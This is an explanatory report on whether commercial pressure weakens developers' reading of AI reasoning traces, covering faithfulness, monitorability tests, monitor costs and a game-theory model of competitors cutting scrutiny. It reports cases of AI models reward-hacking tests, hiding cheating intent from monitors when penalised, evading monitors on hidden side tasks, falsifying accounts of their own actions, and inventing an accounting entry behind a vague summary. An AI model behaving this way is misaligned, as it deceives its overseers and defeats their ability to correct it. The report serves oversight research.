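# Commercial pressure, the scrutiny of AI reasoning traces, and AI governance

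## What is a reasoning trace, and what counts as genuine scrutiny of it?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that an AI model writes while it works on a task, before or between its answers and actions. Most of it is in ordinary language, so a person or another AI model can read it and look for errors, cheating or plans that nobody asked for. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already do some of this with their own systems.

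Reading traces takes money and time. It can delay a product, expose methods that rivals would like to copy, or turn up facts that embarrass the company. The companies best placed to read traces therefore have reasons to read less, and so do deployers, the organisations that use these models in their own work or products. Yet some laws and voluntary commitments rest on the assumption that somebody is reading them. To judge whether commercial pressure has weakened the practice, and what that would mean for AI governance, we first need to know how much anyone can learn from a trace.

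### The raw trace and the summary

Suppose a shop owner asks a model to reconcile accounts that are £412 out. The model writes that one supplier's £400 invoice appears twice. It removes the duplicate, then writes that it cannot account for the remaining £12, but that entering it as a bank charge would make the totals agree. It enters the bank charge and truthfully tells the owner that the accounts now balance.

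The raw trace is the text exactly as the model wrote it, including the made-up bank charge. Developers often show a summary instead, which is rewritten and usually shorter. Here the summary might read "Found a duplicate invoice and resolved the remaining difference." Nothing in that sentence is plainly false, but it leaves out the made-up charge, the one detail an accountant would want. Developers have a commercial motive for showing summaries, because visible reasoning makes it easier for a rival to train its own model on the outputs of theirs, a practice called distillation.

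### Why the text might be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect that readers can learn something from traces. About forty researchers signed the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and much of the later work builds on it.

One reason is that models need the trace for long reasoning. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the Transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. While it computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers of the network to later ones. To use a late layer's result in the earlier layers, the model has to write it down and then read its own text. Any sufficiently long chain of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Models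 learn from human writing first and tend to keep using words as people do, though they could in principle write the steps in a private code.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The £12 bank charge is probably an example, since it isn't hard enough to need written working. Korbak and colleagues regard this habit as useful but not robust, and they could not say how much of the success of trace reading so far comes from habit and how much from necessity. The difference matters because a habit can change, and this one might change if training penalised long traces or if a model learned that someone was reading them.

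Training also affects what appears in the trace. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final results, without grading the reasoning behind them. The trace can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. If a developer starts to grade the trace itself, for instance by penalising any mention of cheating, the model may stop mentioning cheating but still cheat. A change of architecture could also keep such intentions out of the trace. Researchers have built models that do more of their work as latent reasoning, in internal numerical states that never become text, and the argument from necessity does not cover those models.

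### Faithfulness and its limits

The main weakness of all this is that a trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a trace reflects that computation. The classic demonstration adds a hint to a question, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The model's answers shift towards the hint, but its written reasoning never mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026), a comparison of openly downloadable reasoning models, cites such results as part of growing evidence that stated reasoning is often unfaithful.

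A trace can also fail by being unreadable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this property legibility, meaning whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, whatever its relation to the underlying computation. Overseers ultimately need monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a system's reasoning, actions and outputs what it is doing, and in particular whether it is misbehaving. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why their employer, OpenAI, measures monitorability and cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. They consider full faithfulness hard or impossible to measure, and it is a stricter standard than oversight requires. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip writing that two times two is four, which makes its trace less than fully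 faithful, but any reader who knows that fact can still follow the work.

For a time the argument from necessity seemed to contain the problem. Failures to mention a hint came from questions the model could have answered without writing anything, so the trace might simply have been a justification composed after the fact. On hard tasks, where the model needs the text, the trace ought to be dependable. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with difficult classification problems, including medical diagnosis. They counted a trace as necessary if the model, answering directly, gave the target answer less than 1% of the time. Then they compared how often it reached that answer with a given fact about the patient present (p₁) and with the fact absent (p₀). The quantity

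R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the target answers that the fact must have influenced. If a model reaches the right diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the record states the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not, then sex played a part in at least a fifth of the correct answers. It may have played a part in more, because it can also contribute to answers the model would have reached anyway.

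On one difficult diagnosis task, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues suggest how a model can need a trace to complete the task without needing it for the influence a monitor is looking for. The model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step.

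They ran these experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, using harmless tasks as stand-ins for misconduct. A patient's sex influencing a diagnosis is very different from a plan to sabotage something, and they hypothesize that traces become dependable when the concealed matter itself requires sustained reasoning. Traces may therefore still reveal elaborate schemes, but the result gives much more reason to doubt that they will reveal bias or any other influence that takes effect in one short step. Korbak and colleagues had already cautioned that not every dangerous action needs much reasoning.

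### How much monitors gain from reading

The case for reading traces anyway is that it beats not reading them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's account of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, a monitor (a second AI model) tries to predict some fact about the first model's behaviour that the experimenters can establish by other means. The evaluations come in three types:

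- Intervention: the experimenters change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect that the change affected the answer.
- Process: human experts list the few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to tell which one the model took.
- Outcome: the output has a property that can be checked, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything gets zero.

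In almost every setting, monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and giving the monitor more computing improved its performance faster when it could see the reasoning. Monitorability was weaker in some tests, and very low in one that checked whether reasoning about flattering the user shows up in the trace. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though this takes extra computing, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. OpenAI concluded in December 2025 that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but that conclusion needs qualifying. In the model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI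 reported a "substantial decrease" and concluded that auditing has to develop methods beyond the trace.

OpenAI presents the gain from reading as curves, not as one headline figure. A plainer number comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, in a smaller experiment. METR gave AI agents an ordinary main task and a side task to complete without alerting a monitor, drawing on six main tasks and nine side tasks. It set the alarm threshold so that monitors would wrongly flag 5% of innocent runs. When OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without its reasoning and 80% of the time with it. (METR's opening summary puts the gain at over 50 percentage points, which does not fit these results. A rise of 28 points is about 54% of 52, and that may be what the summary meant.)

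Reading the reasoning helped monitors much less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be partly because METR had only summaries of Claude's traces, but monitors also caught Claude very often without any reasoning to read, which left little room to improve. METR describes the work as early. It used few tasks. The agents had to hide the side task from the monitor, but METR had not optimised them to do so or tried to get them to conceal their reasoning as well, so better-prepared agents might escape detection more often.

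A stronger monitor does not make up for a reasoning trace that contains little information. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) covers models trained on flawed rewards, some of whose traces on coding problems shrank to short, uninformative phrases. The paper reports that replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two versions of the monitorability score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

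Researchers have not settled how to measure any of this. In OpenAI's original paper, monitorability on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. With 30 samples in each condition, a hint will appear by chance to have an effect on about half of the problems where it has none, and the old method kept those problems. The corrected method uses some of the samples to decide whether a problem counts and the rest to score it. After the correction, too few valid problems remained late in the run to report a score. Bürger and colleagues argue, more basically, that intervention experiments usually cannot establish when an influence was absent. Such experiments therefore cannot show that a monitor was correct not to flag one, which is half of what OpenAI's score measures.

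Spotting a hint or identifying a theorem is also quite different from spotting misconduct, which only the outcome evaluations test fairly directly. Korbak and colleagues add that a monitor's accuracy alone does not establish whether it is good enough to prevent harm. The evidence that reading traces helps looks solid, but the size of the benefit varies with the model, the task and the method, so METR's 28 points can't be assumed to hold for a different system.

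### The steps of scrutiny

Scrutiny depends first on keeping the traces. If a company deletes them or stores only summaries, no later reader can recover the bank charge. The record also has to be trustworthy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, and roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale falsifications of the agents' own actions.

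The next step is automated reading, because no staff could read everything. A monitor reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags what looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI already uses such monitors on its frontier models and on agents working inside the company. The amount of follow-up work depends on the alarm threshold. At the 5% false-alarm rate in METR's experiment, a company with a million innocent runs a day would get 50,000 false alerts.

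People then have to review all or some of the alerts, and they need enough context and time to judge whether an odd action was innocent. In METR's transcripts, monitors quite often described an agent's stray behaviour accurately but rated it harmless, so a reviewer who sees only alerts would never see those runs. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs would catch some of them.

After an incident, the task changes from spotting trouble to explaining it. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would then establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. That could take weeks or months. For the Hugging Face case, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent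 six days at OpenAI. They had so much text to cover that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their review did not cover OpenAI's remediation plans. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the published report to thirty raw snippets of reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version.

The last step is a third-party audit, in which a body outside the company assesses its systems or practices. Some proposals go further and embed an evaluator inside the developer, with continuing access to models and records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot audit in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact information that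 was not already public, and could leave the pilot without public notice before approving the release of its information. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It stood by its conclusions, but wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### A test of genuineness

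A company can carry out all of these steps without learning anything it did not want to know. Scrutiny is genuine if it could produce an unwelcome finding and that finding could change a decision about training, release or use.

The second condition requires a process through which findings can affect decisions. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them. Some also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. At release they publish a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Korbak and colleagues want system cards to include monitorability results and developers to use those results in decisions. If readability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. Some responses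 make matters worse. If a developer responds to a bad trace by training the model not to write such things, the finding has affected a decision, but later traces may no longer reveal the problem.

Two hypothetical developers are about to release the bookkeeping model. The first keeps raw traces from its trials. A team that does not answer to the product manager reads the alerts and a random sample of the other traces. The company has decided in advance to delay the launch if the rate of invented entries exceeds a set limit. The team finds the £12 bank charge and forty more like it, so the company delays the launch by a month while engineers look for the cause.

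The second developer runs the same monitoring software, but on summaries, and only after launch. Its alerts go to the product team, which raises the threshold whenever the queue grows too long, and nobody who reads them has the authority to suspend the product. This process fails on both counts, because the summaries omit the bank charge and a reviewer who found it some other way could do little more than file a note. Both companies could truthfully write in a system card that they monitor their model's reasoning. The first developer's process would have passed even if its team had found nothing, because the team could have found the £12 and the company could still have changed the launch date.

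## What does scrutiny cost, and why might competitors cut it?

The careful developer in the bookkeeping example paid for a monitor and for people to read its alerts, and went a month without a new product to sell. Its rival paid for the monitor and little else. A company that scrutinises reasoning traces can face five burdens: the computing that runs the monitor, the delay for users while it runs, the staff who review alerts, the revenue lost when a finding postpones a release, and any performance the developer gives up to keep the reasoning readable. Running the monitor is the easiest of these for a company to point to, and it may well be the smallest.

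### Reading and following up

Take an invented but plausible case. A company's model produces 1 million transcripts a day, each 10,000 tokens long. That makes 10 billion tokens, and a monitor that costs $0.50 per million tokens reads them all for $5,000. Suppose it flags 0.1% of them. Reviewers then face 1,000 alerts a day, and at 15 minutes each they need 250 hours. At $100 an hour this costs $25,000 and takes about 31 people working eight-hour days. (It takes nearer 44 if alerts arrive seven days a week and reviewers work five.)

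So five-sixths of the $30,000 daily bill pays for people. Using a monitor at half the price saves $2,500 a day, while raising the alarm threshold enough to halve the number of alerts saves $12,500. Raising the threshold also needs no new software, and the company can still truthfully claim to monitor every transcript.

Suppose 100 of the day's transcripts contain real misconduct, and the monitor catches 80 of them at the old threshold and 60 at the new one. The company has saved $625 for each extra case it misses. That might be reasonable if the cases are all £12 bank charges, but terrible if even one is an agent breaking into another company's servers. The manager sees the saving at once but may never hear about the 20 extra missed cases.

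At this scale, the alarm threshold in METR's experiment would produce 50,000 false alerts a day, which would cost $1.25 million a day to review. A company with this much traffic would have to set a much stricter threshold or leave most alerts unread, and either way it would catch less.

A monitor could cost much less or much more than $0.50 per million tokens. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for access to AI models, offers a small OpenAI safety model at $0.075 per million input tokens. At that price, the reading would cost $750 a day. However, OpenAI built the model to classify content, and it might be poor at noticing subtle sabotage. If the company paid $5 per million tokens for a much stronger monitor, the reading would cost $50,000 a day, twice as much as the reviewers. The ranking of the costs therefore depends partly on how good a monitor the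 company wants.

Most published figures for the computing that scrutiny requires are for a related task, checking whether users are trying to misuse a model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some of the company's launches. An earlier Anthropic system for blocking dangerous requests added 23% to computing and refused 0.38% of live traffic, which limited how far the company could deploy it, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor adds about 1%. It needs less because a probe of the model's internal activity, which uses very little computing, screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. OpenAI likewise puts small, fast classifiers in front of its slower safety reasoner in areas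 such as biology.

If monitoring of traces follows the same path, the cost of computing will soon be a weak excuse for not doing it. It may not follow that path all the way, because a cheap first stage works only if trouble is easy to recognise, and a request for a weapon is probably easier to recognise than slow sabotage. OpenAI has also tried a cheaper second check, in which the monitor reads the model's replies to follow-up questions about what it did. A company needs to run this check only on the cases it wants to inspect more closely. In results OpenAI describes as preliminary, it improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly.

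Delay is a separate problem, because a monitor takes time to reason about what it reads. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that the model can be slow and expensive. A company can make the user wait while the monitor checks each action before it takes effect, or run the check afterwards, when the monitor can report harm but not prevent it. If an agent takes 50 actions and checking each one beforehand takes two seconds, the user waits an extra 100 seconds. A product team could reasonably object to that delay, particularly if a rival's agent doesn't have it.

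Staff time is the hardest cost to shrink. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that manual review of agents' actions "almost certainly won't scale", giving the example of a person trying to check more than 10,000 lines of complex code. Automated monitors do the first reading, but somebody who understands the code still has to review an alert about those 10,000 lines, which will probably take more than 15 minutes. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, however, Guan, Wang and colleagues remark that false alarms from deception monitors had not been a big bottleneck on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is an anecdote without figures, and a company's own engineers are presumably easier to monitor than the general public.

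These costs are all small compared with the cost of delaying a launch. In the invented case, monitoring and review cost about $11 million a year. If the company expects a new model to bring in $10 million a day, a finding that delays the launch by 30 days postpones $300 million in revenue. The company will earn some of that later, but if a competitor launches in the meantime, it will lose some for good. A company can therefore afford to run monitors and staff them properly, and still have a strong reason to keep their findings from delaying a launch.

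### Two meanings of the monitorability tax

Researchers call the fifth cost, lost performance, the "monitorability tax," a term they use for two different sacrifices.

One is the decision not to train on the trace. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a frontier model on coding tasks and rewarded it for passing tests. The model found ways to pass without writing working code. An older model, GPT-4o, monitored it. For two cheats that had spread through nearly all the training tasks, GPT-4o caught 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. Its precision, the share of its alerts that matched one of those two cheats, was slightly lower with the reasoning (77% against 81%), though some of the other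 alerts may have flagged other real cheats.

The obvious next step with a monitor that good is to penalise whatever it catches. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They rewarded one version for passing the tests, and another for passing them without setting off a monitor that read its trace. The second version wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor now caught almost none of this cheating, because the model no longer wrote down what it was about to do.

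A commercial developer might find that trade attractive. The penalised model is better by every measure the developer can easily see, but the developer loses the ability to find out what remains wrong with it. The performance a developer gives up by refusing the trade is the tax in its first sense. Baker and colleagues chart the difference in performance but don't reduce it to a single figure. Early in training the penalty seemed to have no drawback, since it made the model more capable without making it cheat more. A developer who knew when the hiding was about to begin could stop just before then and give up little performance. The experimenters could see that moment because they had built tasks with an independent check for cheating. Ordinary training often has no such check, which is why they suggest leaving the trace alone.

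Baker and colleagues also list more everyday reasons to interfere with reasoning traces. A company that wants to show reasoning to customers must make it comply with its usage policies, and a company that wants to save money will prefer shorter traces, which give a monitor less to read. Showing customers a cleaned-up summary addresses the first motive, because the model can still write freely. Baker and colleagues see no equally easy substitute when the motive is lower cost or better performance.

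The other meaning of the tax concerns which model to run. Guan and colleagues trained a family of models, varying the computing used in initial training by a factor of about a hundred. They then gave each model the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared monitorability between models that scored equally well on standard tests. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

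OpenAI sometimes uses "tax" for the extra computing that a smaller model needs to match a larger one by reasoning for longer. If the company had instead spent that computing on letting the large model reason for longer, the large model would have scored somewhat higher than the small one, and OpenAI also calls this gap a "tax". It describes the trade as slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability.

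The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may account for part of the pattern, and the medium-sized model sat well off the trend. The capability tests resembled the training material, so they don't show how well the smaller model would do on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left waiting time out of the comparison, and a customer who has to wait twice as long for the same answer may well consider the delay the largest part of the tax. Guan and colleagues do show that a company can already increase monitorability through its choice of model and reasoning effort. Those choices can also reduce it, since monitorability was generally quite low when models wrote only short traces. A company that tries to save money on each answer can therefore reduce scrutiny without intending to.

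Both of these taxes look modest, but a larger one may come from architecture. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that models that don't reason in human language might deliver comparable performance at lower cost. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention potentially significant gains in efficiency and capability, though they add that no developer has confirmed using a latent-reasoning architecture in a frontier model. Nobody can say how large this tax is until such a model competes with the best models whose reasoning is readable. By then its developer will have spent a lot of money on it and will want to sell it.

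### A game between two developers

The cost of keeping reasoning readable depends on what a company's rivals do, which makes it harder for the company to weigh that cost against the benefits. Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem because everyone might benefit if developers kept monitorable designs, but each developer may abandon them for fear of being outcompeted.

A small game shows how competitors could end up cutting scrutiny. Two developers each choose between keeping their AI's reasoning readable and switching to a cheaper design whose reasoning nobody can read. The numbers are invented and represent each developer's long-run profit after paying for any accidents and repairs.

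| | B keeps readable reasoning | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps readable reasoning** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 11 |
| **A switches** | A gets 11, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B keeps readable reasoning, A gets 10 by keeping it and 11 by switching. If B switches, A gets 5 by keeping it and 7 by switching. A does better by switching in both cases, and so does B, because the game is symmetrical. So both switch and get 7 each, when they could have had 10 each by keeping readable reasoning. Neither has to be reckless or indifferent to safety for this to happen. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

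Suppose switching carries a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or a damaged reputation. A penalty of more than 1 makes keeping the better choice if the rival also keeps, because 11 minus the penalty is less than 10. A penalty of more than 2 makes keeping the better choice whatever the rival does, because 7 minus the penalty is also less than 5.

If the penalty for switching is between 1 and 2, each company wants to keep readable reasoning if its rival does and to switch if its rival switches, so its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Davies and Bearman make roughly this argument. They write that most frontier developers appear to regard monitorability as important, but that each may hesitate to preserve it without assurance that competitors will do the same. They argue that shared disclosure of monitorability measurements would provide that assurance. In the original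 game, with no penalty, assurance would achieve nothing, because a company certain that its rival would keep readable reasoning would still earn 11 by switching. Disclosure can solve the problem only if something else already makes switching moderately unattractive, or if disclosure itself does so by embarrassing a company that switches.

Repetition could also help. Developers release models again and again, and a company that switches today may find that its rival has switched by the next release. It then gains 1 in this round and loses 3 in every later one. Let *d* be the value a company puts on the next round relative to the present one, so that *d* = 0.5 means next round's profits count for half as much. Switching doesn't pay if

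3*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 1,

which holds when *d* is at least a quarter. Most companies are probably more patient than that. But the calculation assumes that the rival notices at once. If it takes one extra round to notice, the switching company collects its advantage twice and *d* has to be at least a half. It may be hard to tell from outside how a competitor's model reasons, so slow detection seems likely. And if the companies believe that whoever gets ahead now will stay ahead for good, the later rounds count for little, and the threat of retaliation with them.

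The payoff of 7 is the most doubtful figure in the table because it rests on the assumption that both companies end up worse off if both switch than if both keep readable reasoning. The harm from an unmonitored model may fall mainly on other people, while the companies keep the savings. If both switching gave them 10.5 each, they would prefer that to both keeping readable reasoning and would have no reason to make a pact. The penalty needed to make keeping it the better choice, whatever the rival does, would rise from 2 to 5.5. The conflict would then be between the industry and the public, and promises between companies couldn't resolve it. Delaney and colleagues allow for this by comparing the developer's cost with the benefit to society, and they match their policy options to the size of the difference.

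AI developers have acknowledged this pressure through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that commercial and technical pressures could end the ability to read models' reasoning. It recommends treating monitorability as a key safety feature, and suggests that a developer might give up a slight improvement to a model if the change would make its reasoning much harder to read. Two of its main recommendations, against training traces to look nice and in favour of designs that need written reasoning, apply only "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. This is reasonable engineering advice, but the "all else equal" condition is rarely met in a competitive market.

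### Is there really a tax to avoid?

The game assumes that unreadable reasoning gives a company an advantage, but some evidence suggests that the advantage is small or, in some cases, negative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small open models with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for readable reasoning, and tracked monitorability on the same kind of 0-to-1 score that OpenAI uses. Averaged over the two models, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 at its peak in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training material. After that it mostly levelled off, though it fell by 0.04 with training on mathematics alone and rose by another 0.09 with a broad mixture of material.

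Material that taught the models to follow detailed instructions helped most. Adding a final stage of it after training on other subjects raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 in the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the smaller one. If this holds for frontier models, a developer could make reasoning somewhat more readable at little expense by changing the order of its training material.

Training does not always improve monitorability, however. Training on science alone made one model markedly less monitorable on coding and on a test for deliberate underperformance. Allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes improved a model's performance while limiting its monitorability, which is the trade-off the tax describes. Xiong and colleagues also attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to models giving a narrower range of responses and attending more to the prompt. They did not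 find that the answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning, so the higher scores may overstate the benefit to a monitor. The models tested had 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, making them far smaller than anything a frontier developer sells.

Changing a model's architecture doesn't necessarily make its reasoning unreadable. DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma, refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as monitorable as its ordinary counterpart, even though it wrote less reasoning. The researchers caution that it still works through its blocks in order, which may explain the result, and they suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways the text doesn't show. So a company could adopt a faster design and keep much of its model's monitorability, but it would have to test the model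 to find out.

Scrutiny also brings a company direct benefits. A coding agent that makes tests pass without fixing the code is a bad product. Baker and colleagues ran their monitor while the frontier model was still training, and it exposed flaws in the training tasks that engineers could then repair. The monitor detected one of the two widespread cheats before any person had noticed it. Given these benefits, the $11 million a year looks much like ordinary spending on quality control. However, Baker and colleagues point out that if engineers repair only the flaws the monitor finds, training may slowly favour cheats it can't find. They had seen no evidence of this so far.

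A company benefits most from reading traces when it catches faults that annoy customers, and least when it catches faults that could cause rare, severe harm to people who aren't customers. It might therefore pay for a lot of trace reading out of self-interest and still look mostly for faults that annoy customers, when the severe harms matter more.

Customers, insurers and courts could give developers some of the missing incentive for scrutiny. The shop owner whose accounts contain a made-up bank charge would presumably pay a little more for a model whose developer would have caught it. But she can't tell which developers are careful, because careless ones can also truthfully claim to monitor their models' reasoning. A bank or a hospital could require more detail about the monitoring in its contract. An insurer could charge less to a developer that reads raw traces and acts on what it finds,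 if the insurer had some way to check.

Liability could matter more, since it would put a price on accidents that the company now leaves out of its calculations. Suppose that cutting scrutiny raises the yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment by one percentage point. The added expected cost is $20 million a year, nearly twice what the monitoring costs, so a company that believed those figures would keep its reviewers. But liability can also discourage scrutiny. Stored traces and unanswered alerts are evidence that a company could have known about a problem, and a cautious lawyer might advise keeping fewer of both. Whether the threat of a lawsuit increases scrutiny probably depends on whether courts treat failing to look as a fault in itself.

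Reputation is the one incentive that has been tested. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI's report of reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra attracted considerable scrutiny, including questions from a US senator. OpenAI released the model anyway, and they conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. In the terms of the game, the penalty was apparently smaller than the gain from releasing the model. The penalty also fell on a company that had measured the decline and published it. A competitor that never ran the measurement would have had nothing to report and would not have faced those questions.

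## Is the reasoning of new models becoming harder to read, and is commerce the cause?

OpenAI measured a fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. It may be partly true that the company traded readable reasoning for profit, but reasoning can become harder to read in several ways, some of which involve no decision about readability.

### How traces become less readable

A model's language can drift during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results without grading the wording. If private abbreviations or a mix of languages work as well as plain English, nothing in this training corrects the drift. Korbak and colleagues warned that enough of it could erode the habits models learn from human writing. Developers use this training to improve performance, and the drift is an unintended side effect.

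Rewarding presentable or short traces is a more deliberate step, for which Baker and colleagues listed product polish and lower cost as motives. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI renewed a commitment not to put this kind of direct pressure on the traces of its frontier reasoning models.

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing any steps, and this may be hard for any developer to avoid. The first and largest stage of training teaches a model to predict text. Researchers measure its success by perplexity:

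perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Every developer tries to lower this number. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) presents evidence that models reliably do more work without putting their reasoning into words as perplexity falls. If that is right, a company could lose readable reasoning by making a better model, even if that was its only aim.

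Architecture has caused the most argument. A hypothetical Transformer with 100 layers can perform a chain of about 100 steps, each depending on the last, if it answers immediately. If it first writes 1,000 tokens and reads each one back, the chain can grow to about 100,000 steps. A looped Transformer passes its internal state through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. Two passes would give this model about 200 steps per token, none of which appear in the reasoning trace.

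The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice and so works like a 44-layer model without storing more weights. Looping is meant to improve performance and reduce cost somewhat, though it mainly saves memory, since the second pass takes about as much computing as the first. A model that loops twice still has to write things down to reason at length, but one that could loop hundreds of times on a hard problem might not, and its developer would then have much less reason to expect anything useful in its trace.

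### What the tests found during 2026

At the start of the year, the results looked reassuring. Researchers from OpenAI and three universities tested controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about its own trace, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't shape its trace on request probably can't shape it to mislead a monitor either.

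Most of the 13 models scored below 10%, although they followed instructions about their final answers between 38% and 69% of the time. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 was supposed to avoid the term "XOR", wrote in its trace that it had already used the term, and then used it four more times. The Decoder gives the best score as 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives it as about 15.4%. Both put the lowest at 0.1%.

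Larger open models had somewhat more control, but reinforcement learning cut it to less than a tenth. In March, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. The researchers were more guarded, calling their own measure a proxy, and they had not tested whether further training could raise the scores.

In May the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. The report forecast, with much of the forecast resting on opinion, that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, identifies more than twenty ways this could happen and adds that some of the loss could go unnoticed because many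 of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace reasoning in text.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9% of the time in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. At that length GPT-5.6 Sol managed it 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Short traces are easier to control than long ones, but these comparisons use traces of similar length, so length can't explain the jump. Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, whereas the same kind of training had lowered controllability in the earlier study.

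Controllability is about what a model can do when asked. OpenAI also ran tests in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything, and its traces were still less informative than Sol's. They were shorter, more often empty or nearly so, and more likely to omit the evidence a monitor needed. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote at length, though it remained in a test of destructive actions and in one that checked whether a patient's stated opinion had swayed a medical answer. A monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, but one that saw only actions and final answers did better.

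OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside innocent-looking text. The risk may therefore lie mainly in misconduct that requires little reasoning, which fits the finding by Bürger and colleagues that models don't write down influences that act in a single step. The 60.9% figure measures obedience to harmless instructions about style and wording, not the share of traces that mislead.

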